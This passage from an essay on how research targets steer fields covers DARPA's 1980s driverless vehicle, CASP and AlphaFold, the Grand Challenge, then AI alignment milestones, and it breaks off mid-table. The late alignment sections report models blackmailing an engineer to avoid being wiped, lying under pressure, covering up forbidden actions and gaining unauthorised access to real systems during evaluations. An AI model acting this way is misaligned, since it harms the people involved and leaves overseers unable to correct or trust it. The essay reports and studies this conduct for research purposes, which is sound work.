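| 1990 | 80 km/h on the road | Cancelled in 1988 |

This is a good record, but speed is a poor measure of how well a vehicle can see. DARPA said the 1985 run was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle, but by 1977 a Japanese laboratory had built one that followed white lines at up to 30 km/h, using specialised hardware. In the late 1980s a German team reached 100 km/h on the autobahn with simple road-edge detectors and no way to detect obstacles. Martin Marietta's sensors could reliably detect only objects at least two or three feet high, so its engineers chose off-road routes without smaller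 obstacles. The vehicle completed about three-quarters of its cross-country drives, on a course that a person in a pickup truck covered at 10 km/h.

The first phase cost just over $13 million, not including separate contracts for vision research at universities and companies, which were supposed to supply the vehicle with new methods.

### Working for the next demonstration

The demonstrations came before the research that was meant to support them. DARPA added the May 1985 demonstration to the schedule late, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. Martin Marietta had to assemble a vehicle quickly from off-the-shelf parts. Most of the vision researchers did not receive their contracts until 1985, and three groups waited until 1986 for theirs.

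The engineers then spent most of their time on whatever the next demonstration required. They ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration. After the first demonstration, they concluded that they had wasted too much time on work "not appropriate to proof of concept". An early road-following program assumed that the ground was perfectly flat, which made it fast but inaccurate on hills. One subcontractor's obstacle-avoidance software worked only on roads, so the company could not even try it in a car park. The need for speed also led the team to neglect problems best studied slowly, such as how to divide an image into meaningful regions.

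Outdoor conditions were much harder than anyone had expected. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and dirt tracked onto the road by heavy vehicles confused the vision system, as did the low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the road surface. A general solution would have taken years of experiments, many of them unsuccessful, and Martin Marietta could not risk a failure in front of the press.

University researchers were supposed to test their own programs on the vehicle but seldom got the chance. Even when it was free, they had trouble using it because Martin Marietta's computers did not run Unix, their usual operating system, and the company had no connection to the ARPANET, the network over which they could have sent their code.

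A panel of officials and researchers visited the test site in November 1987, the day after the vehicle's most successful road demonstration. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon told DARPA that the project was "too much demo-driven" and that the company spent its time "shopping" for existing techniques. DARPA quietly dropped the milestones, then cancelled the project the following April, days after Kelly left the agency. The army, the intended customer, had never shown much interest. One officer complained that the vehicle would be an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white.

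Roland and Shiman conclude that the vehicle "stifled" the technology it was meant to advance. They had some reason to be critical, since DARPA commissioned their history and then withdrew its support. Kanade also had a reason, since his university was running a competing vehicle. But much of Roland and Shiman's evidence comes from the engineers' own statements and from decisions made at the time, and it supports a good part of their conclusion.

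### Navlab and its successors

The competing vehicle was Navlab, a Chevrolet van that carried its computers and several graduate students. Carnegie Mellon proposed it in May 1985 because researchers there expected Martin Marietta to have little time for experiments. The university offered to build two for less than $1.2 million, but budget cuts reduced this to one. At first, Navlab moved at 10 centimetres a second. Its designers could work at this speed because nobody had promised Congress anything about the van. Their software passed data between modules through a "whiteboard", adapted from the blackboard in Hearsay-II, which had lost to Harpy ten years earlier.

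Carnegie Mellon also produced ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer by watching a person drive. Its designer wanted to avoid adjusting the vision software by hand for every kind of road. By 1991 it had driven at over 80 km/h, a year after the date in DARPA's plan. Strategic Computing's managers had put little faith in neural networks, so they would not have arrived at ALVINN by following a schedule built around the methods they favoured.

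Martin Marietta's vehicle was the first mobile robot to combine a colour video camera with a scanning laser that measured distances. For its cross-country drives, Hughes Research Laboratories supplied software that linked route planning closely to sensor data, so that the vehicle could react quickly to a gully or a bush. This led to designs that combine slow planning with fast reactions. The National Research Council judged in 2002 that unmanned ground vehicles could not have reached the performance they had by then without such designs. DARPA resumed work on autonomous vehicles in the early 1990s, this time with the army's support. William Whittaker, whose laboratory had converted the Navlab van, later led Carnegie Mellon's teams in DARPA's desert races of 2004 and 2005.

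### Five years or six months

The speech researchers had much more time between tests than Martin Marietta did. Reddy's group deliberately built several "throw-away" systems to learn from, and Harpy combined the best parts of two of them. Martin Marietta had about six months between its first two demonstrations, which was too little time to throw a system away and replace it, even if its engineers had known how to build a better one.

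Defenders of the speech programme can point out that a narrow task was a sensible place to begin. Researchers had almost no experience with connected speech in 1971, and a target of 10,000 words from any speaker would probably have produced five years of failures. The actual target favoured Harpy over Hearsay-II, whose designers intended it for sentences that might not fit a fixed grammar. But DARPA paid for both, and Harpy did not drive out the other designs.

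The case for the vehicle is mainly political. If Cooper was right about Congress, promises with deadlines helped win the money for all of Strategic Computing, including Navlab and the new speech research. The first phase of the vehicle cost only about 2% of the planned $600 million. Nobody can say whether Congress would have funded the programme without the vehicle. The demonstrations also made engineers deal with sunlight, dirt and bad roads when most vision research took place indoors. In 1986 Martin Marietta began to incorporate Carnegie Mellon's software, which suggests that the project was becoming more useful to researchers shortly before it ended.

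Even so, the demonstrations misdirected much of Martin Marietta's engineering between 1985 and 1987. They cost several million dollars a year, and the software written to pass them was of little use elsewhere. In July 1985 the company had proposed a better plan, which was to run one vehicle for demonstrations and another for university experiments. DARPA supported Navlab instead, and this protected research on driverless vehicles from most of the damage.

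DARPA could also have shown Congress a different kind of progress, from its naval planning system. It set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, where officers tried each version on the same data that the headquarters received and told the developers what to change. Roland and Shiman consider the system the most successful of the original applications. The comparison with the vehicle is a little unfair, because planning software was much closer to practical use than computer vision. And an interested customer did not guarantee success, since the pilot's assistant had the air force's strong support but never went into service.

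## What separates these targets from ones that worked

A list of famous failures cannot show which features of a target cause trouble, because successful targets may share them. For comparison, many researchers credit two contests with steering their fields well. CASP has tested predictions of protein structure every two years since 1994, and the DARPA Grand Challenge was a desert race for driverless vehicles held in 2004 and 2005.

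### CASP and its blind test

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does in a cell. Biologists can read the sequence cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment is slow and sometimes fails, so they wanted to predict the shape from the sequence.

In the early 1990s several groups seemed to be making rapid progress in predicting protein structures. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) reports that real uses of the methods did not confirm this. Some of the successes may have been "postdiction", meaning that the researchers already knew the structures they were predicting. The computational biologist John Moult and others started CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) to rule this out.

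The organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have not yet released or, in some cases, not yet solved. Entrants typically have three weeks to submit predictions, and most of the proteins are harder than average, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results, knowing each team only by a number.

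Since 1998 CASP has used a score called GDT-TS. A program lays the predicted structure over the real one and measures how far each amino acid is from its proper place. If P₁ is the percentage within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms and so on, then

GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

Very roughly, a score of 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall shape is right, and 70 means the local shape is right too. Above 95, a prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

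Suppose one prediction for a protein of 100 amino acids puts 60 of them within 1 ångström of their places and the other 40 about 30 ångströms away. It scores 60. A second prediction puts all 100 about 9 ångströms away and scores zero. An older measure, root-mean-square deviation, squares the errors before averaging them. On the same overlays, it would rate the second prediction better, at 9 ångströms against 19 for the first, even though the second places no amino acid correctly.

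The first results were poor. The organisers wrote that "plenty went wrong with these predictions" and considered this the main value of the exercise. Entrants then got better at finding a protein's known relatives and copying their shape, but physics-based methods worked only for small proteins. Lupas and colleagues say that progress largely stopped between 2002 and 2016. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow improvement from the mid-1990s to 2016, though entrants still could not predict the shapes of difficult proteins.

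An old idea ended the standstill. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins can reveal which parts are neighbours. Better statistics made this workable from about 2010, and neural networks improved it greatly from 2017. In 2018 the best scores on hard proteins rose from around 40 to over 60. DeepMind's AlphaFold came first that year, although it made the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins.

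### AlphaFold2 and its uses

In 2020 AlphaFold2 achieved a median score of 92.4. On the hardest proteins it usually scored over 80, while the next-best predictions were below 60. One assessor, who knew the group only by a number, remarked that it was either close to solving the problem or cheating. Lupas's group had X-ray data for a protein but had failed for almost ten years to work out its structure. AlphaFold2's prediction let the group solve it easily, and the answer could not have been leaked because nobody had known it.

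DeepMind soon applied the program to nearly all human proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million free predictions. *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph) reports that researchers have used them in work towards a malaria vaccine and hardier crops.

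CASP's organisers moved on to harder problems. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) found that by 2024 most predictions for single proteins were probably as close to the experiments as experimental error allows. AlphaFold's methods had also brought huge gains on complexes of several proteins. On RNA, deep learning did no better than older methods, probably because it had far fewer known structures to learn from. The organisers also made the test more realistic by withholding, at first, how many copies of each protein a complex contained. Entrants at the 17th contest, in Rome in late 2026, competed on that task too, according to 毛 and 杨's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026).

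One criticism of CASP is that its main score covers a single fixed shape for each protein. Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and nobody can yet predict these changes reliably. Moult's 2020 statement that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem therefore applies to one benchmark, not to structural biology as a whole.

Another criticism is that CASP gets too much credit for the progress it measured. It recorded a 14-year standstill without ending it. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, stresses that AlphaFold was built on decades of experimental structures and earlier prediction methods. Lupas and colleagues estimate that the data took many billions of dollars of public investment. By comparison, NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* award was $638,990 in 2023.

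The best evidence that the contest steered research is Moult's account of why DeepMind chose the problem. He told Randolph that the company could "show whether they succeeded or not in a clean way". Moult co-founded CASP and may overrate it, but his explanation fits the timing, since DeepMind entered the contest in the same year that Randolph says it began work on AlphaFold.

### The DARPA Grand Challenge

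DARPA cancelled its first driverless vehicle in 1988. By 2003 Congress had set a goal that one-third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015, and DARPA decided to offer a prize. DARPA (2006), its report to Congress, describes the first race, which offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours with no human help. On 13 March 2004, 15 vehicles set out and none got further than about 7 miles. One hit a fence, and another reversed when it encountered sagebrush.

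DARPA doubled the prize and ran a second race, over 132 miles, on 8 October 2005. It received 195 applications, up from 106, and chose 23 finalists after site visits and trials. Teams learned the exact route two hours before the start. Five vehicles finished, four of them within the time limit, and all but one of the 23 went further than the 2004 leader had. Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours, averaging 19.1 miles (31 km) an hour.

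*Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) explains that DARPA supplied 2,935 points along the route, so no vehicle had to plan its own way across the desert. A vehicle that simply steered from point to point by satellite positioning would probably have failed on a narrow mountain pass, where the team suspected that driving 66 cm further left would often have been fatal. The lasers on the vehicle Stanley measured the ground up to 25 metres ahead, which was too short a distance for high speed. Its software therefore used the ground that the lasers had found safe to learn what safe ground looked like in images from a camera, which had a longer range.

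The team also kept its own measure of partial success, the average distance between failures that needed a human driver. This rose from 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005. In the last 418 miles before the qualifying trials, Stanley had no such failure.

In 2007 DARPA held a third contest, in which vehicles drove in traffic in a mock town (Montemerlo, 2008). Oshkosh, the truck maker behind the fifth finisher, had already adapted its system for a military cargo truck. R&D World presents the races as part of the history that led to today's robotaxis. In 2014 DARPA was citing the original race as a model for its newer contests.

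The desert races left out much of what makes driving hard, because nothing on the course moved unexpectedly. When Stanley caught up with a rival, officials stopped the other vehicle so that Stanley could pass it as a stationary obstacle. Thrun and colleagues acknowledged that Stanley could not drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks.

The races also cost more than DARPA spent on them. DARPA spent about $9.8 million on the 2005 event, including the prize, but the teams had to raise their own money, and the semi-finalists alone had more than 1,000 members. Carnegie Mellon, whose vehicles came second and third, had worked on driverless vehicles since the 1980s with DARPA's support. The prize probably brought together earlier progress as well as leading to new progress.

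DARPA's vehicle project of the 1980s is the closest comparison to its 2004 race, because the same agency set both targets. A public failure would have threatened the earlier project, but when every vehicle failed publicly in 2004, DARPA ran the race again. Computers, sensors and satellite positioning had also improved enormously between the two projects, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to the design of the contest.

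### The cases compared

| Target | Who set it | What it stood for | Cheapest route | Partial credit | Effort or money drawn | Carry-over | After a hit or miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Turing, 1950 | Machine intelligence | Small talk and a persona | Very little | A few small grants | Little | Models passed; no agreed consequence |
| Loebner Prize | Hugh Loebner, 1991 | Progress towards the Turing test | Canned replies | Rankings, but no reward for unfinished work | About $80,000 in grants, over $200,000 from Loebner | A free chatbot language | A winner every year; grand prize unclaimed |
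| World chess champion | AI researchers, later Fredkin and IBM | Human thought | Fast search and hand-tuned scoring | Yes, ratings | Millions of dollars at IBM, decades of university work | Poor at first, better once combined with learning | IBM dismantled Deep Blue |
| Fully automatic translation | Researchers and US agencies | Cheap access to Russian documents | A program fitted to chosen sentences | None in ALPAC's definition | About $12–13 million | Some, to linguistics and later systems | Most funding stopped |
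| BLEU | IBM researchers, 2002 | Translation quality | Matching the reference's wording | Yes | Nearly all of the field's papers | Good | No fixed level to reach |
| Speech understanding | DARPA, 1971 | Understanding of speech | A restricted artificial grammar | Yes, error rates | $15 million | Good | Dispute over success; funding stopped |
| Driverless vehicle | DARPA, 1983 | A battlefield scout | Existing methods tuned to the test site | Yes, speed and distance | Just over $13 million in the first phase | Mixed | Cancelled after mostly meeting its targets |
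| CASP | Structural biologists, 1994 | Structures without experiments | Copying a related protein or a public server | Yes, GDT-TS | 110 groups in 2024 | Good for complexes, poor for RNA | Harder categories |
| Grand Challenge | DARPA, 2003 | Military supply runs without drivers | Satellite positioning, probably not enough | Yes, distance | $9.8 million in 2005, plus the teams' costs | Good | A repeat after the miss, then a race in traffic |

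### Six design questions

The comparison suggests six questions to ask about a proposed target:

1. Would the cheapest way to reach the target still be worth having?
2. Is there partial credit?
3. Is the material unseen and the judge independent?
4. Do the methods work on a second task?
5. Is the target just beyond present methods?
6. Is it settled in advance what follows a hit or a miss?

Entrants usually find the easiest way to score well, so a sponsor should set a target for which the easiest method produces something the sponsor wants. The Loebner Prize got canned replies. In CASP, the easiest method was for years to copy the shape of a related protein, which gave biologists a useful model. Even in CASP, some groups relied on others' work. For the protein that Lupas's group had struggled with, 11 of the 20 highest-ranked entries came from groups that had submitted a public server's prediction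 as their best answer, sometimes with small changes.

It is hard to foresee the easiest way to meet a target. Shannon expected brute-force search to play weak chess, and he was wrong. But a sponsor can ask likely entrants how they would cheat, since an entrant may know, as Weintraub did, exactly how to expose his own Loebner entry.

A measure that gives partial credit helps a sponsor decide whether to continue funding. ALPAC had such a measure in Carroll's scale but did not base its main verdict on it. CASP's score showed researchers that they were stuck, which they might otherwise have been slow to admit. A scale can still reward the wrong thing, as BLEU sometimes does.

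Testing on unseen material with an independent judge protects against programs fitted to the test. Garvin built the 1954 dictionary around his own sentences, and Martin Marietta's engineers chose off-road routes without small obstacles. CASP's organisers and DARPA kept the test material secret and had someone other than the entrants judge the results. These safeguards don't make a poor target a good one, since the Loebner Prize also had independent judges, and nobody knew in advance what they would type.

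Testing entrants on a second task shows whether they have learned anything general. AlphaFold2 passed such a test when it helped solve a structure that experimenters had been unable to solve, and its methods later worked on protein complexes. Deep Blue never faced a second task. Shieber, an early critic of the Loebner Prize, later argued that awards should go only to systems that are replicable and open to other researchers, according to Scientific American. Outsiders could then try the second task themselves. Other researchers had already reproduced and extended much of the AlphaFold team's work when DeepMind broke up the team, whereas IBM had dismantled Deep Blue.

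A target should also be within reach in the time allowed. The Kremer Prize met this condition and fully automatic translation did not. DARPA's advisers improved the speech programme by cutting its vocabulary. The driverless vehicle's targets were mostly reachable but came too close together. CASP also met the condition, although its main problem took 26 years to solve. Entrants could aim for a few more points every two years, and the organisers kept the contest going when entrants fell short.

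Agreeing beforehand on what happens if a target is met or missed makes it harder for a disappointed sponsor to abandon useful work, or for a satisfied one to stop too early. DARPA's speech programme suffered from the lack of such an agreement. CASP entrants can expect another round in two years whatever the scores. CASP's organisers also made protein complexes a separate category in 2014, six years before AlphaFold2's success. The Grand Challenge did less well, since DARPA did not officially announce the second race until three months after the first had failed.

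### Cases that fit badly

Chess does well on most of these questions. Ratings gave partial credit, opponents played moves no programmer had seen, and the rules decided who had won. The Fredkin Prize set reachable stages and fixed the reward for each. Yet the case that computer chess misdirected research is stronger than the case against several targets that did worse on these questions. Its weaknesses were that the easiest route to winning taught researchers little about thought and that there was no second task. A sponsor therefore cannot simply count favourable answers, because one bad answer may outweigh four good ones.

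Whether a method carried over to other problems also changed with time. Search proved useful well beyond games once programs learned their own scoring, so a sponsor who wrote it off in 1997 would have been wrong.

The Turing test does badly on nearly every question, but it did AI research little demonstrable harm because few researchers worked towards it. The questions concern how a target would steer the people who follow it, while whether anyone will follow it depends on money and prestige.

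The speech programme is an exception in the opposite direction. Its target allowed a shortcut and had no agreed consequence, but the research was valuable, partly because DARPA had also paid for Harpy's rivals. WMT's human judges provided a similar safeguard for BLEU. None of the six questions covers rival approaches or a second measure, though both seem to limit the damage from a flawed target.

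### What nine cases can support

These cases are not a fair sample of research targets. Most are included because critics complained about them, and CASP and the Grand Challenge are included because they succeeded. There may be blind contests with careful partial credit that achieved nothing, but few people would have heard of them. The nine cases are also not independent, since DARPA set three of the targets and Carnegie Mellon competed for all three.

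Two successes will also have many features in common by chance. If 40 features had no effect on success and each were present in half of all targets, two successful targets would share ten of them on average. The other seven cases help rule out such coincidences, but none of the six questions cleanly separates the two successes from the rest. Six yes-or-no questions allow 64 combinations of answers, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them, which is too few to show how much weight each question deserves.

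Hindsight also affects the answers, especially to the question about present methods, because a target that someone soon reached looks reasonable afterwards. In March 2004, when the best vehicle had covered 5% of the course, a sensible engineer could have called the Grand Challenge far too hard.

The evidence for particular faults is stronger than the evidence for the list as a whole. Documents from the time directly explain several faults, such as the fitted dictionary of 1954, and these explanations do not depend on the number of cases. The questions are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in a proposed target than for predicting that it will succeed.

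A better trial would be to answer the six questions for each new contest before anyone knows its outcome, then check years later whether the answers distinguished the useful contests from the others. The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* describes one candidate, the Virtual Cell Challenge, in which entrants predict how cells respond to genetic changes. Researchers at the Arc Institute launched it in June 2025, hoping to repeat CASP's success.

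## Milestones for AI alignment

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, has produced famous targets of its own. Several are recent or unfinished, so readers can apply the six design questions to them with less hindsight than to chess.

The field has no agreed measure of success, partly because no experiment reveals whether a model is aligned, as laboratory work eventually does for the shape of each protein in CASP. People also disagree about how a model should behave. Serious failures may be rare, so a model can behave well in thousands of tests and badly in the next one. A deceptive model would also behave well during tests, and the systems that worry researchers most do not exist yet. Researchers have therefore relied on substitutes such as deadlines, benchmark scores and good behaviour in staged tests.

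### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve within four years the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good at alignment work as a person, then use it to do most of the remaining work.

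In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI said that solving the problem of aligning AI much smarter than humans would include convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that it was solved. This let outsiders help judge success, but OpenAI did not specify which outsiders or what evidence should convince them. The goal was also far beyond existing methods. Leike said in an interview that nobody really knew how to align such a system. He hoped people could avoid having to, because aligning the next generation of models was substantially easier.

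The team did find a way to give partial credit. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a weak model train a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising a machine smarter than themselves. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the stronger one recovered:

recovered share = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*).

If a weak model is 60% accurate, and a strong model is 90% accurate after training on correct answers but 75% accurate after training on the weak model's answers, the strong model has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. When GPT-4 was trained on answers from a model at the level of GPT-2, it recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks, and nearly 80% with a better method. It recovered much less when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer. OpenAI could have used this measure to track progress every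 year, although a small model's mistakes may not resemble a human supervisor's.

OpenAI was vague even about the computing power. One person familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the company never explained whether it meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The first would be four times as much as the second. Half a dozen people said that the team never got anything close to the promised amount and relied on a much smaller share of the regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. These sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team with more than three of the four years left.

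The main fault was that OpenAI and the researchers had not agreed in enough detail on what OpenAI would provide and for how long, a problem that had also hurt DARPA's speech programme. OpenAI never provided the resources it had promised, so it would be odd to say that the goal misdirected research. The researchers did not miss the target either, because OpenAI gave up long before the deadline.

### The 2027 interpretability goal

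Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set a narrower goal that concerned interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Testers can question a model and watch what it does, but Amodei compared this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wanted something like an MRI scan that would reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power.

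Most single neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders can find combinations of neurons, called features, that each correspond to one concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the total. Researchers also traced a few chains of features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated features for Dallas, then Texas, then Austin.

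The goal's wording makes it unclear what would count as success. "By 2027" could mean the start of that year or the end. "Most model problems" is hard to measure because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Amodei also wrote that he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), so the 2027 goal must have meant something less.

Anthropic had already tried an exercise that avoids the problem of not knowing how many flaws a model has. One group deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other groups had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Anthropic could have turned this into a target, such as finding nine in ten planted flaws in a contest run by outsiders. Partial progress would be measurable and it would be clear whether the target had been met,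 though tools that find planted flaws might still miss natural ones.

Researchers at Google DeepMind already had doubts about the methods. In March 2025 its interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler technique at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful request. In December the team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. It now chose problems that stood in the way of a safe outcome from human-level AI, and measured its progress on proxy tasks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gave an example from Anthropic, where researchers had wanted to make a Claude model less aware that it was being tested. Adjusting the model's internal activity in one direction had worked better than more complex methods.

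Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components. Over the previous year it had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read their written reasoning may miss more. Another was the need to find out why Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

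Work that becomes useful in 6 to 18 months would do so between June 2027 and June 2028, so some of it would come too late even if the deadline is the end of 2027. Still, the two teams gave up a method more than the goal. Complete reverse engineering was one possible way to detect problems, and they now work on detection more directly.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the skills and tools the Google DeepMind team developed in its earlier research transferred well to other safety problems. Researchers have an obvious reason to think well of their own skills, but the team also admitted that its previous strategy had been less promising. A critic could reasonably say that both teams should have compared complex methods with simple ones sooner. It would be much harder to show that they could have developed today's tools without first trying to understand models in detail.

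### Safety scores that follow capability

Benchmarks avoid vague wording by giving every model a score. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether higher scores on safety benchmarks show that models are getting safer or only that they are getting better at nearly everything. They call it "safetywashing" to present general improvement as progress on safety.

They began with the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined these into one capability score per model, weighting the tests so that the result captured as much as possible of the variation between models. This single score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed. If there are *n* models and *d* is the difference between a model's two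 ranks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Suppose five models, ranked by capability, are A, B, C, D, E. If a safety benchmark ranks them B, A, C, E, D, Σ*d*² is 4 and the correlation is 0.8. If it ranks them C, D, A, B, E, Σ*d*² is 16 and the correlation is 0.2. The table gives approximate results for four real measures, with signs set so that a positive correlation means more capable models look safer.

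| Measure | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations | 0.8 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.8 |
| Calibration error | Being as confident as its accuracy justifies | 0.2 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for making weapons | −0.9 |

A laboratory could therefore raise its scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA by training a more capable model, without doing any safety research. The same change would make its WMDP results worse unless the laboratory removed dangerous knowledge from the model.

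The choice of score can matter as much as the property it is supposed to measure. Ren, Basart and colleagues found that the Brier score, another common measure of a model's confidence, tracks capability very closely. It averages the squared difference between the model's stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero, and so does one that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. But their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, because the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right.

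Defenders of the benchmarks can reply that some kinds of safety ought to improve with capability. A model that knows little medicine will give dangerous medical advice even if it is well aligned, and a model that misunderstands instructions cannot follow them safely. These improvements can be real even when the correlation is high, but a high correlation suggests that they may arrive without special effort, which matters to a funder deciding what to pay for. Companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, which would explain some of the correlation.

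A low correlation with general capability proves little by itself. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation near zero and measure nothing. Ren, Basart and colleagues recommend that researchers report the correlation and design safety benchmarks whose scores are not determined by general capability. This is good advice, but researchers also need evidence that a benchmark predicts how models behave outside it.

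*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) followed this advice and tried to separate honesty from knowledge. It first asks a model neutral questions to establish what it believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else. A model that sincerely repeats a misconception counts as honest but inaccurate, while TruthfulQA would mark it wrong. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and many leading models lied readily under pressure. This supports the suspicion that TruthfulQA had largely measured knowledge. MASK shares a lead author and several other researchers with the study that gave the advice, so it applies the idea more than it independently tests it.

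### Training for a staged test

Knowing right from wrong is also different from acting on it, so a model that would correctly answer a multiple-choice question about blackmail may still commit it. In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models from several companies faced invented dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to have it wiped, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. One reasoned that this "could be considered blackmail" but went ahead because being wiped would stop it from pursuing its assigned goal.

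*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested ways of training Claude out of this behaviour, using three staged situations that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22% of the time on average.

Claude first generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, and the researchers trained the model on about 10,000 responses that did not take the bad action. This reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then added instructions that encouraged the model to think about ethics as it wrote the responses, for example by being open about its uncertainty and strongly opposing deception. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned from the responses alone. This worked far better, apparently because the new responses explained why the bad action was wrong instead of just ignoring it.

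Another dataset looked much less like the test. In its conversations, a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice, so the model never has to decide what to do itself. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how Claude should behave. The table shows the results and the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words).

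| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the staged tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The quality of the advice was crucial. Without the final rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

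Training on the larger set of similar dilemmas and training on the advice scored equally well on the staged tests. But training on similar dilemmas did not improve results on a separate automated audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. This is another example of Goodhart's law, which the researchers could see because they had a second measure.

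Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on this kind of staged dilemma, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in other ways. Still, both models scored close to zero on the blackmail test, so the test could have been misleading on its own.

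Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Tests on a smaller model suggested that the benefits last through later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had first read different documents about how they were supposed to behave. This may help to explain the earlier results, since the same examples of good behaviour can teach a model different lessons, and an explanation can influence which one it learns.

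These are the best-designed experiments discussed here on how well alignment training generalizes, but Anthropic produced the training data, the staged tests and the audit. The researchers say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

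Real incidents tested the new training methods more harshly than the blackmail test did. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security evaluations. In a separate evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic had used the new training methods on every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards. The circumstances were unusual, because the testers had switched off safeguards against hacking, and in the first three incidents a faulty setup had left the models connected to the internet. But Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task, which is very close to what the blackmail test was meant to detect.

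### The case for flagship alignment goals

The table gives brief answers to the six design questions for each of these milestones.

| Design question | Superalignment | 2027 interpretability goal | Safety benchmark scores | Staged tests |
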